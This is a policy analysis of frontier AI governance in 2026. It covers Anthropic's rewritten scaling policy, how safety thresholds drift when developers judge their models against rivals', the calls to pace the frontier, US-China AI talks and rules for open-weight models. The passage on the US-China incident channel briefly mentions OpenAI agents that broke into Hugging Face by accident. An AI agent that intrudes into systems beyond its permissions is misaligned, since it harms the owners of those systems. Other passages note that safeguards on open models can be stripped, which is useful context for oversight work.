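In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to pause. According to Semafor, an executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reported that Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

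The rewritten policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic plans to keep its protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as they are now. It recommends that the industry secure the weights of very advanced models well enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing them, but it won't promise to meet that standard alone.

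Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, includes an appendix on competitors. Its main commitments concern "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automated research. The table shows what Anthropic has promised in each situation. Its commitments do not cover the case in the third row.

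| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no rival will soon have one | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every rival that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed those rivals' overall reduction of risk, delaying if necessary |
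| At least one such rival cannot make that argument | No specific duty to delay |
| A rival adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

New developers make the third situation more likely, because one secretive newcomer is enough to release Anthropic from the duty in the second row. If each rival with a highly capable model has an independent 80% chance of giving Anthropic strong evidence that it is safe, the chance that all of them do so is 64% with two rivals and 33% with five.

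In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause in any circumstances it thought appropriate, and the July version adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases its commitments don't cover. The July addition is a statement of intent, and outsiders can't easily show that Anthropic failed to consider pausing.

The policy also makes it harder for Anthropic to use rivals as an excuse. If Anthropic thinks the industry's overall risk is high and continues partly because its own contribution is small, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'. It must also explain the benefits of continuing and what it did to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors, must all approve.

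Opinions of the rewrite differed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, says that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards, though the analysts' initial reaction was "rather negative". *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. It also asks why any other company should make this promise if Anthropic can't.

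### Europe's "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU Code of Practice allows a different kind of comparison. A signatory can skip some checks on a new model if it is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model, meaning that it does no better on relevant tests and has no known difference that would increase the risk. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a template for companies that applies this rule. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) exempts the developer from repeating its full risk assessment every six months and from giving independent evaluators access to the model.

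Comparing a new model with a reference model saves work when a company releases a minor variant of a model it has already assessed. It is also safer than comparing the new model with whatever a rival has released. The reference model must have passed a full assessment under the code or have been on the market before the code appeared. The developer must also know enough about the reference model and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable, so a competitor's reckless release would be a poor reference.

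The Code's security rules depend more on what rivals do. In METR's template, the duty to protect weights against theft doesn't apply to a model if anyone can download a more capable one. Guarding the weaker model's weights would achieve little. But each stronger open release exempts more closed models, even if its developer was wrong to publish it.

Europe's allowances are also subject to a law, the AI Act. According to the text published by the European Commission, following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act, so a company can't prove it complies just by comparing its model with another.

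### How small steps add up

As with open releases, companies that judge each new model against a rival's latest one can pass a limit that none of them would have crossed alone. Suppose two developers, A and B, rate the danger of every model from 0 to 100, and neither would release anything above 20 on its own. Each already offers a model rated 10. Both then decide that a new model is acceptable if its rating is no more than 3 points above that of the other's current model.

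| Release | Model it is compared with | Danger of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| A's first | B's, at 10 | 13 |
| B's first | A's, at 13 | 16 |
| A's second | B's, at 16 | 19 |
| B's second | A's, at 19 | 22 |

The fourth release crosses the line. B can truthfully say that it added only 3 points, as A could after each of its releases. If B had stayed at 10, A could not have gone beyond 13.

After n releases, the danger is 10 + 3n points. Smaller steps only delay crossing the line. With steps of 1 point, the eleventh release still crosses it. Having more developers speeds this up. If each developer releases a model every six months and may make it 3 points more dangerous than the most dangerous one available, two developers can cross the line in a year and ten in about ten weeks.

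A stricter rule, that a model may be no more dangerous than the rival's, keeps the danger from rising only if both companies measure it accurately. If each overestimates the danger of the other's model by 1 point, each new release can be 1 point more dangerous than the last, while both companies believe the danger is not rising. Companies that want to release a model have a reason to overestimate the danger of their rival's.

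OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's helps, but it doesn't limit the danger that remains after safeguards. Suppose a rival's model has a danger of 20 before safeguards, and its safeguards block half of misuse, leaving 10. OpenAI's model has a danger of 40, and its safeguards block 70% of misuse, leaving 12. OpenAI's safeguards are better, but its model is still more dangerous. The condition on overall risk should rule out this case, but it might not rule out a series of smaller increases, none of which is "meaningful" on its own.

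An absolute limit would stop the drift. If A and B both keep a ceiling of 20 whatever the other does, A can still release its model rated 19, but B cannot release the one rated 22. A shared allowance would also work, such as a rule that all releases after a certain date can together add no more than 10 points. Somebody would have to keep count, and every developer would have to accept the result. Anthropic thinks the best solution is for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all relevant frontier developers.

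### Could DeepSeek's tiers drift?

DeepSeek's tiers could drift in a similar way, because they move whenever a stronger rival model appears. Suppose a DeepSeek model scores 50 for hacking, while the strongest open model scores 45 and the leading closed one scores 65. DeepSeek's model is L2, so the company must compare it with its red lines and get its ethics committee's approval before publishing the weights. If another company then publishes an open model that scores 55, DeepSeek's unchanged model drops to L1 and needs only the ordinary assessment.

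Closed models can have the same effect on the strictest tier. If the leading closed model scored 65, a DeepSeek model that scored 66 would be L3, and DeepSeek would have to document a safety margin below its red lines. If Anthropic then released a closed model that scored 75, the DeepSeek model would fall to L2, which doesn't require that margin. A growing American lead would loosen the rules for DeepSeek without making its open models any safer.

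DeepSeek's red lines are meant to set an absolute limit, and they would stop the drift if the company applied the same fixed lines to L1 models. The ordinary assessment is the weak point, because if a careless developer publishes a model that crosses DeepSeek's red lines, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would count as L1 and would not get the special analysis, even if it crossed them too.

### The case for conditional promises

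Anthropic defends its policy by arguing that the total risk from all developers matters more than the risk from any one of them. Anthropic wrote that if a careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company also could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

A calculation shows when this is right. Suppose a careful developer would have a 2% chance of causing a disaster if it led the industry, and a careless one would have a 10% chance. If the careful developer has a 60% chance of leading and the careless one has a 40% chance, the overall risk is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10% = 5.2%. A long pause would reduce the careful developer's own risk to 0.5%, but it would also cut its chance of leading from 60% to 30%, so the overall risk would rise to about 7.2%.

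The answer changes if the rival is less dangerous or the delay is shorter:

- If the rival's risk were only 3%, the long pause would reduce the overall risk slightly, from 2.4% to about 2.3%.
- If a short delay cut the careful company's risk to 1% and its chance of leading only to 58%, the overall risk would fall from 5.2% to about 4.8%, even with the more dangerous rival.

The argument therefore supports clauses about long pauses better than clauses about short delays. It also depends on who makes the estimate. If two companies each believe they are the careful one, both will refuse to pause, and at least one is probably wrong.

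Conditional promises can also remove the advantage of staying out, as they did in the simulations by Han and colleagues. They can raise standards as well as lower them. If Anthropic matches a rival's better safeguard and the rival does the same, both become safer. This works best for safeguards that are easy to copy, and Anthropic's general promise to match rivals covers only those.

### Have companies actually relaxed anything?

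The strongest evidence of relaxation is Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause. Anthropic was preparing for a problem it expected, and wrote that the situation in which one developer pauses while others race ahead without strong protections "has not yet arisen". The promise was meant for exactly such cases, so withdrawing it early matters even though existing safeguards stayed in place.

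OpenAI promised to announce any adjustment it made under its own clause, and it does not appear to have announced one. It may have had an opportunity to adjust in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3 with strong hacking capabilities and weak safeguards. OpenAI would decide whether K3 counted as a "high-risk system".

Some recent decisions went the other way. According to 刘, OpenAI published an account on 18 November 2026 of how it manages risk from training to release, and said it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards. How much the pause set OpenAI back depends on how long it lasted and whether OpenAI put the chips to other good use in the meantime.

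Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer-term delay (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026). It also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing its models to safety projects. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the decision.

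The delay is short compared with the gap between the leading models and Chinese or open ones, which most estimates put at four to nine months in early 2026. It matters more against American rivals, since no model has recently led Epoch AI's scale for much more than three months. Outsiders can't check when Anthropic would otherwise have started training, but moving so many people off frontier work suggests a real sacrifice. In February, according to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Anthropic's delay shows that a company can do so at least briefly.

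Chinese companies also became more careful in late 2026, although they were behind. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, including independent tests for severe risks, which no major Chinese AI company had done before. Alibaba kept its most powerful new model closed. Thorbecke argues that such safety work weakens the American claim that competition with China prevents the United States from slowing down, but doubts that it is enough.

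### The call to pace the frontier

On 12 September 2026, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that investing in safety was no longer enough, because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer. He said companies also had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, had already spoken against slowing down.

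A company that fears slowing down alone needs support from several rivals. But the executives supported a general idea, and they could still disagree about how much to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to letting the industry regulate itself at all, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that held every company back equally would tend to preserve the leader's position.

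Amodei's November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), put more emphasis on legislation. He wrote that how companies build AI matters enormously when "a sizable number of actors" can do it, including whether developers are willing or required to hold back a model when something looks wrong. 刘 reports that he also proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help develop more capable successors.

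### Why China objected

The September plan called for worldwide pacing, which Amodei said would need China's cooperation. But he also wanted democracies to keep the largest possible lead over autocracies and supported export controls on advanced chips. China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia as saying China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American companies.

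China's position makes sense for a country that is behind. If everyone stopped for a year, Chinese companies would remain several months behind for that year, and they would still lack the best chips afterwards. If there were instead an absolute limit on dangerous abilities, American companies would reach it first and have to stop, while Chinese companies could continue until they reached it too. That might be easier for China to accept, but it would conflict with Amodei's aim of keeping the lead as large as possible.

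The two sides disagreed less about the dangers. In the same month, China published a third edition of its AI safety governance framework, covering autonomous agents, cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement. The researcher Gabriel Wagner saw more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume. Tang Jie of Z.ai also said that recursive self-improvement would require international cooperation, according to Thorbecke.

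On 6 December Amodei said that the American industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China. Ma reports this in the state-run *Global Times*, citing Reuters, and quotes Liu Wei of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, who accused Amodei of applying "a zero-sum logic" to risks that all of humanity faces.

Amodei's condition is like a company's conditional clause, but applies to a whole country. It is more convincing for a long pause than for a short one. If Chinese companies are four to nine months behind, a six-week pause by every American developer would still leave a lead of roughly two and a half to seven and a half months, while a year's pause could eliminate it. A pause might also slow Chinese progress, because Chinese developers learn from American models, but nobody knows by how much.

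### The lawsuit over slowing down

Companies that coordinate on safety also risk breaking competition law. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the American government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not have to wait for a waiver.

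American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but it doesn't stop a company from independently following a rival's example. So the subscribers will have to show that the executives did more than publicly express similar opinions. Subscribers could still have a complaint if companies agreed to delay better products, since customers would pay the same price for less.

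The legal risk probably depends on how a company words its promise. A promise to slow down if rivals do the same could look like an offer to those rivals, especially if they publicly accept it. A company can adopt a fixed limit on dangerous models without asking what others plan to do.

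## Can rules written for a few companies be extended to many?

Rules written for a few companies can be partly extended to many. Governments can cover many developers with rules that apply to anyone who spends enough, rents enough computing power or sells in a given market, whether or not they have agreed to the rules. But governments can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, so they also have to prepare for models that the rules fail to control.

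The table shows which of the small-club premise's four assumptions each proposed route still needs. "Partly" under control means that the route needs that assumption only for duties that apply after release.

| Route | Few developers? | Identified in advance? | In control after release? | Willing to sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More signatories on existing pledges | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
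| Linked national pledges | Partly | Yes | Partly | Only at home |
| Rules that apply automatically | No | No | Partly | No |
| Duties on cloud providers and hosting sites | No | No | No | No |
| Conditions for selling into a market | No | No | Partly | No |
| Agreements between states | No | By their own government | Partly | Governments must be |
| Tiers for open-weight release | No | If voluntary | No | If voluntary |
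| Preparation by defenders | No | No | No | No |

### What happened to DNA screening?

Companies that sell synthetic DNA have already faced a similar problem. A customer sends a company a genetic sequence, and the company makes the DNA and mails it. In 2006 a Guardian journalist bought a short piece of smallpox DNA this way.

In 2009 five leading companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Members agreed to compare gene orders with a database of dangerous sequences, verify their customers and refuse orders they couldn't clear. They estimated that they had about 80% of the world market. That share overstates the protection, because a customer who wants to avoid screening will look for a supplier in the other 20%.

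Cheaper technology then made staying outside more attractive. Synthetic DNA cost roughly $10 a letter around 2000 and less than 10 cents two decades later. If checking an order costs $10, the check adds 0.1% to the price of a 1,000-letter gene that sells for $10,000, but 10% to one that sells for $100, so a supplier that skips it can undercut its rivals noticeably. Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines that print short pieces of DNA, with no outside supplier to check the order.

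In a test reported in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them. This suggests that recruiting the remaining companies would not be enough if their checks were easy to fool.

The American government first issued voluntary guidance in 2010. In 2024 it planned to require scientists with federal funding to buy from suppliers that screened. The requirement was due to start in spring 2025, but in May President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy within 90 days. They missed the deadline. Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, 16 years after the consortium began.

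The comparison with AI works best for hosted models. A DNA company sees every order, much as OpenAI sees every request to its servers. A developer that publishes weights releases them once, and people can then copy them without limit. Governments keep lists of dangerous pathogens to screen against, whereas AI developers still disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them. Software can check most DNA orders quickly, while a thorough test of a frontier model can take weeks.

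### Adding names to the Seoul list

The simplest way to extend the rules is to invite more companies to sign the Seoul commitments. Singer supported this before the Paris summit of February 2025, arguing that company promises could serve until governments put something permanent in place. The British government added four companies that month.

A standing invitation would help conveners who don't know which company will matter next. For example, any developer whose model came within ten points of the leader could receive an invitation within a month. Under this rule, conveners would have invited Moonshot, DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Alibaba in 2026. The companies could still have declined, and Alibaba and DeepSeek had already gone more than two years without signing.

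Companies could also do the recruiting, as the DNA suppliers did. The closest equivalent in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 to share safety research. Amazon and Meta joined later. An association founded by American companies may have trouble attracting Chinese ones, especially while the two governments are competing.

More signatures also don't guarantee more safety work. Eight of the 20 Seoul signatories never published a full safety framework, and a 21st might not either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counted twelve developers with published frameworks and argued that outside assessment can expose gaps and encourage developers to fix them. Publishing those assessments may therefore achieve more than adding signatories.

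### Linking pledges through a shared text

If companies prefer to sign at home, governments could treat a domestic pledge as equivalent to a foreign one. At the 2024 Seoul summit, the European Union and 27 governments, not including China, agreed to work towards shared risk thresholds and compatible risk management frameworks (Computer Weekly, *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*).

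Singer saw the similar wording of the Seoul and Chinese commitments as a basis for bringing the two groups together. But the Chinese text has no threshold at which a company must stop, which is the strongest promise in the Seoul text. Someone would have to add a threshold before the pledges are linked, or that promise would be left out.

Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, have tried to extend such rules to more developers. Their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, first published in July 2025 and revised a year later, has two kinds of limit. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, such as a model giving decisive help with a biological weapon. A yellow line is an early warning that a model is getting close to a red line, and crossing it calls for stronger safeguards. The limits cover risks including cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale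 manipulation and loss of control.

For *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory also tested models against the first version of the framework. Concordia AI ran the biological and chemical tests. The February 2026 update added 17 harder hacking scenarios and a system in which attacking and defending AI teams practise finding and repairing flaws.

Many of the framework's safeguards for a model past a yellow line, such as identifying customers and filtering requests, depend on the developer still running the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Tse, Galeev and colleagues at Concordia AI and Z.ai (November 2026), adapts the framework for models that anyone can download.

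Their solution is to set stricter limits for open models. Suppose a hosted model refuses dangerous biology questions, and skilled testers can get useful help from it only after removing those refusals. Its developer can count the refusals and monitoring as protection. The developer of an open model has to assume that somebody will remove the refusals, so it must judge the model by the help the testers got after removing them. An ability that is acceptable in a hosted model can therefore be unacceptable in an open one.

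Z.ai, which signed in Seoul, helped to write the open-weight version of this shared text, and DeepSeek, which didn't sign, refers to the main framework's red lines in its own policy. Neither company had to join a foreign pledge to do this. But the open-weight version is advice for all developers, and helping to write it didn't commit Z.ai to following it.

Governments that share wording also need shared tests, because two of them may both prohibit models that give "serious help" with a weapon and then disagree about whether a particular model does. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) treats comparable risk categories as an important foundation for governance. With these, a government could at least see which foreign test corresponds to its own. A further step is mutual recognition, in which countries accept each other's test results.

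Chinese institutions have shown interest in mutual recognition of safety tests. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan proposed shared platforms for mutually recognised tests, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). Concordia AI also reported that Zhou Bowen, head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called for work on mutual recognition in March 2026, at the first meeting of a new national working group on AI safety standards.

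In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Paul Triolo calls the laboratory perhaps China's most technically capable evaluator of frontier systems. But it also builds frontier models, so it would be testing its competitors, and Triolo found little public evidence that it can demand access to their models before release. An American regulator would probably want results from a more independent tester.

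### Which trigger catches newcomers?

A law can apply to any developer that meets a condition, including one that doesn't exist yet, so lawmakers don't need to name specific companies. They do have to choose the condition, and the main candidates are training compute, a model's abilities and a company's spending.

| Trigger | When a regulator can apply it | What it tends to miss | How a developer might avoid it |
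|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training starts | Efficient, distilled or small reasoning models | Train just below the line |
| Dangerous abilities | After testing | Dangers nobody has tested for | Avoid looking for them |
| Company spending | From accounts and budgets | Cheap followers | Split spending among several companies |

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for regulating companies, for example through a law covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. They estimated that five to ten American firms were building frontier systems, so a high spending threshold would exempt start-ups and let regulators concentrate their limited expertise on those firms.

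They object to compute thresholds because the numbers quickly go out of date, and also because a model below the threshold can still be very capable. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which became more capable when it had longer to think about a question, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The small model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but almost certainly used less than the 10^26 operations that a vetoed California bill had set as its threshold.

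Regulators would also have to decide which computation counts toward a threshold. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, restart a failed run halfway through, or let a model continue learning after release. Two American states could set the same threshold and still disagree about whether it covers a particular model if only one of them counts the computation used to produce the training data.

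A trigger based on abilities sounds more direct, since abilities are what people worry about. But Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look. The danger may also appear during training, before anybody has run the relevant test.

Regulating the company rather than each model also has advantages once the rules apply. A developer could lose a valuable algorithm to a foreign spy or fail to notice a saboteur among its employees, and neither risk depends on the properties of one model. Two models might also be dangerous only in combination, for example if one is a very capable agent and the other knows more about pathogens. A rule about the whole company can cover all of these risks. It also avoids arguments about whether an update counts as a new model, because the company can report regularly on everything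 it is building.

A developer with a budget of $1.5 billion could try to avoid the rule by creating three companies that spend $500 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American courts and regulators already treat related companies as one in banking, bankruptcy and labour law. They also argue that this would be easy to spot because so few firms work at the frontier.

They take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well below the trigger. The Chinese start-ups show how soon this could matter. Even if salaries and other costs doubled Z.ai's $216 million a year for research computing and MiniMax's $141 million, both companies would fall far short of the $1 billion trigger. Yet Z.ai came within ten points of the best model in July 2026, and MiniMax later judged one of its own models too dangerous to release in full. Lowering the trigger to $100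 million would cover both companies at that level of spending, but might still miss a developer that spent as little as DeepSeek did on V3.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that developers who spend less would need some other rule, but write that "we do not have any very good answer" to what it should be. They argue that the biggest spenders would still need special supervision, because new dangers are likely to appear in their models first.

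A law would leave fewer gaps if it covered any company that passes either a spending limit or a compute limit, and regulated all of that company's risky work. Smaller developers could have lighter duties, such as registering with the government and reporting serious incidents. Regulators would then know about a new company before its model topped a leaderboard. Three American states have passed laws requiring frontier safety frameworks, according to ARI (2026), an advocacy group in Washington. But a state or country can enforce such a law only against developers it has some power over, so control over cloud services and market access matters.

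### Cloud providers and hosting sites

Many developers rent the chips they train on, so a government could regulate the cloud providers that supply them. It could require the providers to verify their customers' identities and report unusually large training runs. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed such requirements for American providers with foreign customers, but it had not finalized the rule when President Biden left office a year later.

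Alvin Graylin (Graylin and colleagues) reports that Chinese frontier developers still train largely on advanced Nvidia-class chips, which they reach through partners outside China. Requiring those partners to report large training runs could reveal a run months before release, even if the developer would never sign a Western pledge. However, Chinese developers would reasonably suspect that the reports might help Washington enforce its export controls. That would give them another reason to move to Huawei's chips, even though practitioners told Graylin that these were about two generations behind.

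Customers could also hide a large run by dividing it among providers. If the reporting threshold were 10^26 operations, a developer could train for a month with each of ten providers, and each would see only a tenth of the total. The providers would notice only if they shared information about their customers.

Once a model is public, cloud providers can supervise some of its use. In early 2026 OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, spread quickly in China, and several agencies warned about its security. Concordia AI reports that the China AI Industry Alliance treated working with cloud providers as the main way to make agents safer, collecting good practices from them and running security tests. This approach suits an industry with many agent developers and far fewer cloud providers.

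Rules can also apply to sites that host weights, such as Hugging Face and China's ModelScope. A skilled attacker can remove a model's safeguards at home, but Tse and colleagues explain that hosting sites still matter because a professional team can publish its altered copy for people without that skill to download. If hosting sites remove altered copies, those people will find it harder to get a model without safeguards, though skilled attackers will not.

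Hosting sites and cloud providers have limited power. Tse and colleagues note that restrictions on the original model often disappear when somebody uploads a modified version. Developers can also avoid hosting sites, as Mistral did when it published some of its early models through BitTorrent, a system in which users download files from one another. Rules for hosts and clouds can therefore work even when there are many developers, but only while most people use a small number of services.

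### Selling into Europe

A government can also set conditions for entering its market, as the EU AI Act does for developers of general-purpose models, wherever they are based. The European Commission gained enforcement powers over these models in August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order the developer to withdraw a model from the market.

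Unlike a pledge, EU law applies to a newcomer from the day it starts selling in Europe. It influenced some companies even before enforcement began, since about 26 had signed the voluntary Code of Practice by August 2025. But the European market matters less to a developer with few customers there. A company can also try to leave that market by excluding Europeans from its licences, as Meta did for some Llama models and Tencent did for some Hunyuan models. Such a licence may reduce the developer's legal risk, but it doesn't stop anyone in Europe from downloading a copy.

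People who modify open models create another problem. Tse and colleagues explain that a person who changes a model significantly can become its legal provider under the European rules. The Commission's guidelines suggest this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For DeepSeek's V3, that would be about 1.1 × 10^24 operations, far more than most companies could afford. Yet someone can undo a model's safety training with a small number of harmful examples. The changes most likely to make a model dangerous therefore use far too little compute to trigger the rule.

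*Beyond the Binary* warns that closed models could face rigorous scrutiny while equally capable open ones receive very little. A developer could then reduce its legal costs by publishing its model's weights. The EU AI Act partly prevents this, because open models with systemic risk lose the exemptions given to other open models. But this applies only to models classified as posing systemic risk, and many efficient models fall below the Act's compute threshold.

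### What can Washington and Beijing agree on?

All ten developers that came close to the lead in 2026 were American or Chinese, so two governments could supervise all of them without having to persuade each company's board. Each government would need to know which companies to supervise, and the Chinese government can identify developers in Hangzhou more easily than the British government can.

The first official US-China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, achieved little. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), this was partly because the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Nearly two years of silence on AI safety followed, until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and the two presidents agreed to start a dialogue between their governments, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch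 AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

The talks then moved faster. On 24 September, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the first meeting had just taken place. Within two days, both governments had confirmed that they would hold regular talks and set up a channel for AI incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), were almost identical, but the two governments couldn't agree on a name for the subject. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, and China's State Council called it an AI dialogue.

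An incident channel is modest but useful. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese power company instead, Beijing might have taken it for an American attack. With a channel, Washington could quickly explain that it was an accident and how to stop the agents. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

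BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November and agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI. Trump gave no details, according to Thorbecke. The United States had tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips shortly before the meeting, so the dispute that spoiled the Geneva talks was still unresolved.

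Experts disagree about what to expect from talks with China on AI safety. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire argues that Beijing won't negotiate in good faith, and recommends a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure over chips. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, is also cautious in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, because past talks descended into grievances or collapsed over unrelated issues. By contrast, MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects years of official statements in favour of global governance, including Xi's call in July 2026 to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

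Speeches are easy to make, so these statements are weak evidence that China would accept limits on its own companies. They do show that loss of control over AI has become an acceptable subject. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, called Xi's July speech his first known mention of that risk. But Graylin heard in Shanghai that regulators still think mainly about information control. He expects proposals about criminal misuse of AI for cyberattacks or weapons to do better than proposals about AI escaping human control.

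Graylin also describes a way to cooperate without much trust. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules to keep their ships and aircraft from colliding. Neither side had to change its laws or stop regarding the other as an enemy. An AI version might include common definitions of incidents, a shared reporting form and tests that both sides recognise. Such an agreement would do much less than a joint limit on dangerous models, but officials could check whether each side was complying with the agreement.

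China has meanwhile started a wider organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Its founders reportedly include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Russia, but no major Western democracy. Its main business is helping developing countries with AI infrastructure and skills, and Xi offered 5,000 training places over five years.

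Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told DigiChina that the organisation was a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. Graylin agrees about the motive but thinks much of its work could complement the United Nations' plans, so he recommends that Western countries take part as observers. The organisation's members could eventually help spread common tests to countries that use AI but don't build frontier models. For now it has no evident power over developers, and without the United States it can't cover half of the leading group.

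### Tiers for open weights, and defences for the rest

Rules for open models don't have to choose between allowing and banning them. Tse and colleagues propose three zones:

- **Green:** the risk is broadly acceptable even after somebody alters the model, so the developer may publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with precautions, such as a staged release or access for approved researchers.
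- **Red:** the model has crossed a red line, and the developer suspends the release.

The boundary depends partly on how well prepared society is. A model that can find flaws in hospital software is less dangerous once hospitals have fixed those flaws, so a developer might move it from yellow to green a year later. Concordia AI reports that two Chinese legal scholars, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University, have suggested a related system, in which a permanent centre would assess open models according to their abilities and how widely they could spread.

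*Beyond the Binary* recommends letting approved researchers download riskier models, as medical databases such as the UK Biobank do with sensitive data. This preserves some benefits of openness, but a leak becomes more likely as more users are approved. If each user has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 100 users and 63% with 1,000. Meta restricted its first Llama model to approved users in February 2023, and the weights were circulating online within about two weeks.

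Developers can make a model safer before it enters any tier by removing dangerous material from its training data. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences, because a few adjustments can't bring out knowledge the model never learned. Some other methods try to make a trained model "forget" such material, but researchers have undone them by retraining the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. But filtering can't stop a user from giving the model a dangerous document and asking it to explain the contents.

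Tiers work only if developers follow them, by choice or because a law requires it, but defensive preparation doesn't depend on any of the four assumptions. A patched browser resists an attack whether the attacker used a Chinese model, an American one or no model at all, and DNA screening can stop an order for a dangerous virus whichever AI system helped design it. Closing the gaps in gene synthesis screening would reduce one of the worst AI risks without any agreement among AI developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan also support very large investment in protecting critical infrastructure if dangerous abilities spread, though they expect defenders to need frontier models.

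Preparation has limits too. It is a collective good, so each company has a reason to let others pay for it, and governments will probably have to fund much of it. It also helps little against dangers nobody foresaw.

### Would wider rules be too weak?

A pledge that everybody will sign may require very little. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent signed the Chinese commitments, which include no threshold for stopping, but none of them signed the stricter Seoul text, which includes one. If conveners had removed that threshold, they would have gained signatories but lost the most important promise.

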